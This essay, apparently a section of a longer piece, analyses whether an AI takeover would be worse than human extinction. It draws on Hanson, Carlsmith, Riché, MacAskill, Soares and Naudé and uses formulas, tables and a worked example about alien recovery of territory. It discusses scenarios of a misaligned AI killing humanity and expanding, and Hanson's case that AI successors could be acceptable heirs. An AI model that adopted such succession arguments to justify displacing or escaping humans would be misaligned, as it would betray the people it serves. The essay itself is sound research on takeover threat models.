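Hanson doesn't think those who expand have to be biological humans. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he argues that future AIs will be our descendants, though people fear them as if they were invading aliens. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture. People are now giving AIs tendencies such as friendship, humour, law and curiosity, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build.

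Some readers said Hanson was speaking metaphorically when he called AIs our descendants, but he replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means it literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing caused and that shares its tendencies. If you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles count as descendants too, though that lineage ends almost at once. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit the most from us, most need our help, do the least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do very well by these standards.

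On this view, an AI-led expansion could preserve both of the things he says are at stake. His view doesn't make every takeover acceptable, because an AI that killed the humans alive at the time would do badly on the point about harm. But he considers a violent takeover unlikely. In *AI Risk, Again* (quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*), he predicts that within a few centuries the world economy will undergo a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He thinks a decade is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI systems. In the Quillette essay, he wrote that AIs were at least decades away from being able to do most human jobs, a forecast that looks much weaker after the progress of the past three years.

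His other argument is that a future without AI would also be strange. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, he asks readers to picture humans evolving and competing for millions of years without AI. Their bodies, minds and values would change radically, and younger generations would keep winning conflicts with living older ones. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* asks why displacement by AIs should worry us more than displacement by later humans. *AI is Acceleration* adds that ancestors could prevent the latter only by gaining unprecedented power over their descendants. Hanson returned to the subject in a September 2026 post, *Don't Other AIs*.

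The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), divides Hanson's view into two claims: that AIs will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He thinks the first needs more argument. Even if developers train AIs to fit into the human economy, the AIs won't necessarily share human values, and laws may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

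Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously but draws a different conclusion. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence the values of future humans as well as AIs. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, including one that wants to maximize suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our reasons. Perhaps Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong. But Hanson says that reasoning has done little to change values, which gives us less reason to expect that we would approve of our descendants. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control them.

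Several of Hanson's readers made the simpler objection that selection explains why creatures favour their descendants, but doesn't show that we should care about anything that fits a broad definition of "descendant". Hanson's own posts seem to use two standards. *What Is At Stake?* values the lives of aliens if they are worth living, even though aliens inherit nothing from us, while his posts on AI value descent. These standards could disagree about an AI civilization that inherited all of human culture but wasn't conscious. It would be a worthy heir if descent is what matters, but its galaxies would have no more value than empty ones if what matters is lives worth living. Hanson accepts in *AI is Acceleration* that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious.

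## Comparing human extinction with takeover by a misaligned AI

If an engineered pandemic killed everyone and no other species on Earth ever built a civilization, grabby aliens could eventually take the galaxies our descendants would have settled. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might also kill everyone, but it could then expand through those galaxies itself and keep the aliens out. For anyone who thinks the AI's future would be worthless, the two catastrophes are about equally bad in an otherwise empty universe, but the AI takeover can be worse if it keeps out aliens whose future would have had value.

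Neighbours reduce the territory humanity could ever hold. Call this territory *V*, measured as a share of the reachable universe, which is all the galaxies that an expansion starting from Earth could ever reach. Neighbours would also take some fraction *f* of *V*, the recovered fraction, if nothing from Earth expanded. If *h*, *a* and *m* are the values that humans, aliens and the AI would produce per unit of territory, the losses are

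Extinction: V × (h − f × a)

AI takeover: V × (h − m)

The second formula has no *f* because it assumes the AI can hold its borders. Takeover is therefore worse than extinction whenever *m* is less than *f* × *a*. If an AI killed everyone and then failed to expand, that would count as extinction here. Both formulas leave out the deaths of people alive at the time, which would be terrible whatever happened in other galaxies.

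### How much aliens would recover

Maxime Riché has tried to estimate *f*. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) proposes two hypotheses: that other civilizations will claim most of humanity's potential territory whether or not we expand, and that they would produce about as much value with it as we would.

Riché's lower estimate of *f* comes from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 work. Finnveden calculated that, under the self-indication assumption, aliens should already have settled about 95% of the reachable universe by the time anything from Earth arrives. Humanity would get the other 5%. If humanity never expanded, aliens would eventually reach 64% of that 5%. Riché's preferred estimate, 84%, comes from measuring areas on a graph of Cook's simulation results.

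If aliens are as valuable as humans and the AI's future is worth nothing, takeover is 1/(1 − *f*) times as bad as extinction. The ratio is 2.8 with Finnveden's figure for *f* and 6.25 with Cook's.

Both figures count the choices of our exact copies elsewhere. Under causal decision theory, an act is judged only by what it causes, while evidential decision theory also includes what the act is evidence for. Exact copies choose alike, as in Cook's betting approach, so an evidential reasoner counts the results of all their choices. Universes where civilizations are common contain more copies, so they get more weight in the decision. Aliens also recover the most in those universes.

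Riché finds that the claim of high recovery is mostly incorrect under purely causal reasoning. In that case, the recovered fraction is below 1% using Finnveden's estimates of how common civilizations are, and below 50% using Cook's.

The self-indication assumption gives crowded universes the same extra weight as evidential decision theory does, so it can also lead to high figures. Finnveden used it to get 64%. A causal reasoner who accepts the assumption can accept that figure too. Applying both the assumption and evidential reasoning counts the copies twice, and someone who rejects both has little reason to expect high recovery.

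Other corrections are smaller. Aliens might arrive billions of years after our descendants would have, and some stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché guesses that this lowers 84% to about 79%. On the other hand, Earth may stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so a new technological species could evolve here and expand in our place.

### A worked example

A simple example illustrates how much depends on the chance that we are alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the universe is crowded, in which case humanity could settle 5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would settle all of that share if humanity went extinct. In the remaining 20% of cases we are alone, so humanity could settle the whole reachable universe, and all of it would stay empty if we went extinct. Assume also that a future settled by aliens is as valuable as one settled by humans, and that one controlled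 by the misaligned AI is worth nothing.

| | Crowded (80%) | Alone (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| AI takeover | 0.05 | 1 | 0.24 |

*Illustrative losses, as a share of the value of a reachable universe full of human descendants.*

If we were certainly alone, the loss from either catastrophe would be 1. An 80% credence in neighbours therefore reduces the expected loss from each by about four-fifths, but makes takeover only 1.2 times as bad as extinction. The 20% chance of being alone accounts for all of the expected loss from extinction. It also accounts for five-sixths of the expected loss from takeover, because we could settle 20 times as much territory if we were alone as we could with neighbours.

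In this example, aliens recover only a sixth of the territory humanity could expect to hold, compared with Riché's 84%. To reach 84% without counting copies, the credence in a crowded universe would have to rise to about 99%. An evidential reasoner could reach it at 80% credence if the crowded universe contained about 26 times as many copies, because everything at stake there would then count 26 times.

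A smaller territory further reduces the difference between the two catastrophes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing with Rob Bensinger, argues that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. What happens within about 250 million light-years of Earth would then still depend on how humanity handles AI. That sphere contains an enormous number of stars, but only about four millionths of the volume of the reachable universe, which has a radius of roughly 16 billion light-years. With *V* that small in the crowded case, the loss from either catastrophe in the example would be almost exactly 0.20.

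### How good alien futures would be

Riché presumes that humanity is typical of the civilizations that might expand. We know very little about how a species' origins affect what its descendants do millions of years later, so Riché thinks we should estimate similar value from humans and aliens. Any species may also need similar traits to create a spacefaring civilization. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring* (2025), Riché guesses that aliens would produce 95 to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humans, but uses 90% to be cautious.

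These figures are speculative. The writer Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks a random species would probably be less compassionate than humans, because humans value compassion highly and another species would probably put something else first. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, points out that humans have extended moral concern well beyond their own tribes but have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

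Soares and Bensinger expect a much larger gap. They think a universe full of aliens would be far better than an empty one, because evolution would probably give aliens some values we recognize. But they put the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only one to two or one to three. They also guess that a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so whatever reached our galaxies could be a misaligned AI rather than the species that built it. They rank a future shaped by humans with well-aligned AI far above one shaped by a random alien species, which they rank far above one shaped by a random misaligned AI.

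If humans would create far more value than aliens with the same resources, the fraction of our resources that aliens would recover after our extinction hardly matters. Suppose aliens would create a hundredth as much value as humans. Even if they recovered everything, extinction would still lose 99% as much value as a takeover by an AI that creates nothing of value. The argument that AI takeover is much worse than extinction therefore depends on aliens being both numerous and good by our standards.

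Riché's hypotheses came up in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Toby Tremlett in March 2025. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found it implausible that humans and aliens would produce similar value, because John has some influence over what humans do and none over aliens. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns how much value each can be expected to produce, not who can change it.

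MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, wasn't fully satisfied with this presumption. If people can act now to make humanity's future much better or worse, it is arbitrary to assume that aliens' futures will match one particular version of ours. He would rather compare humanity's prospects with those of a random civilization, and thinks we could reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse. The presumption of similarity is a sensible starting point, but his objection seems right, because anyone who believes that alignment work makes a large difference must also believe that civilizations can differ a lot.

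### Whether an AI's future would be worthless

John also asked why a misaligned AI isn't an acceptable replacement for humans if aliens are. Riché answered that humanity and aliens both belong to the group of civilizations that may or may not succeed in aligning their AI, while a misaligned AI is the result of failing to align it.

The result of an AI takeover might still have value, for instance if the AIs are conscious. MacAskill put the chance that there would be many conscious AIs after a takeover at 80% or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, doubted it because AIs share none of our evolutionary history. Another participant replied with the example of octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was a simple worm. If octopuses are conscious, then either consciousness evolved more than once or a very simple nervous system is enough for it. At the other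 extreme from MacAskill, Soares and Bensinger are about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of randomly chosen superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

In the worked example, human extinction and AI takeover are equally bad if the AI's future is worth a sixth as much as a human one. If it is worth more, extinction is worse. With Riché's 84% recovery and aliens worth 90% as much as humans, the break-even value rises to about three-quarters. Someone who shares Hanson's view of AIs as our descendants might think the AI's future is worth that much.

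Consciousness could also make things worse. AI systems trained to predict or please people might end up with goals that resemble human values without matching them, and fill galaxies with minds that suffer. In that case *m* is negative, and the loss from takeover could exceed the whole value of the territory.

### What follows for priorities

Riché combines 84% recovery with an alien value of 90% of human value, and concludes that aliens would replace about 75% of the value lost if humanity never expanded. Work on pure extinction risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would then have about a quarter of the long-term value it would have without aliens.

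Riché's more optimistic scenario assumes a 50% chance that humanity builds aligned AI and a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would expand. The gains from changing each probability by one percentage point, ignoring how hard each is to change, are as follows.

| Change of one percentage point | No recovery | 75% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Something from Earth expands, with the odds of alignment unchanged | 0.67 | 0.17 |
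| A misaligned AI stays at home | 0 | 0.50 |
| An expansion from Earth is aligned | 0.75 | 0.75 |

*Gain in value, as a percentage of the value of an aligned human future.*

Recovery doesn't change the value of alignment, but it makes alignment over four times as valuable as preventing extinction. Recovery also creates a reason to keep a misaligned AI from spreading. Riché suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space, then removing that preference if alignment succeeds. This might be easier than it sounds, since an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy it and survive afterwards. But in the worked example, confining a misaligned AI to Earth would only reduce the loss from 0.24 to 0.20, one-sixth of what preventing the takeover would save.

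The same reasoning can lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that human extinction in a pandemic would be better than survival, because humanity could survive and still lose control to AI later. Suppose half of the futures in which humanity survives end in a worthless AI takeover, while two-thirds of alien civilizations turn out as well as a successful humanity. With 84% recovery, aliens would then produce slightly more value on average than Earth would. Riché accepts that recovery could exceed 100% for someone pessimistic enough about humanity. Soares and Bensinger are very pessimistic about humanity's chances with AI, but they explicitly reject leaving the galaxies to aliens because they expect aliens to do much less with them. The conclusion also fails in the worked example, where the chance of being alone keeps survival valuable, and it ignores everyone who would die.

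In the symposium, MacAskill said that aliens had long been one reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction, meaning the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. But he thought aliens could reduce the value of preventing total extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed, unless the universe is more crowded than current estimates suggest. A factor of ten could easily matter less than differences in how likely each catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill put the chance that total extinction becomes unavoidable this century at perhaps 1 to 5%. An AI takeover that killed every human would not count toward that figure if the AI survived.

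Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, thought that a bioengineered pandemic might be the most important extinction scenario, partly because a technological culture like ours may be unlikely to evolve again. Mogensen also worried that efforts to improve values and institutions would lose their effect over time, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that some choices may soon become permanent too, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and whoever settles a star system may be able to defend it. Colbourn questioned whether anyone can align a superintelligent AI at all. If nobody can, the high value the table gives for alignment cannot be achieved, and avoiding a takeover requires not building such an AI.

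All these calculations assume that value grows in proportion to territory, which MacAskill doubts. If it did, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large would be better than a guaranteed flourishing society that fills only the solar system and lasts five billion years. That seems wrong. If value instead has an upper limit that a society in one solar system could nearly reach, humanity loses little value when aliens take most of the universe, and the chance of being alone no longer dominates the total.

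Some people think that creating happy people does no good in itself, and that only those who will exist whatever we do matter. On that view, extinction does no harm to descendants who are never born. MacAskill pointed out that our actions today don't affect which distant aliens will exist, so leaving them resources could benefit individuals who count on this view. An AI that took those resources would harm them, so people who hold this view may have a stronger reason than others to worry about an AI that expands.

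### An argument for building AI faster

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé uses the grabby aliens model to reach the opposite practical conclusion, that humanity should develop AI faster so that it can detect advanced aliens and defend itself. He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be superintelligent AIs, and cites Hanson's estimate that we could meet grabby aliens in around 500 million years. In his view, humanity may eventually fall to an alien AI unless it has advanced AI of its own, which would give it at least a small chance of survival.

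The argument relies partly on the "dark forest" hypothesis that civilizations hide because any that reveals itself risks attack. In Naudé's version, an alien civilization that hears a signal from Earth can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking removes a possible future threat, while the other options bring no benefit, so the aliens strike. But this result follows from the payoffs Naudé chose, and it would change if trade had any value or if an attack took substantial resources or were likely to fail.

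Soares and Bensinger agree that a humanity that never built superintelligence would probably lose its territory, with an 80% chance of falling to aliens or alien-built AI. They still want to delay superintelligence until people know how to align it, and the long timescales are a reason to do so. If contact with aliens is 500 million years away and both sides expand at the same speed, our descendants would lose about three millionths of their territory by starting a thousand years later, ignoring the expansion of space. If the AI's future would be worthless, that delay would be worth it even if it lowered the chance of takeover by only one in 300,000, as long as humanity survived the wait.
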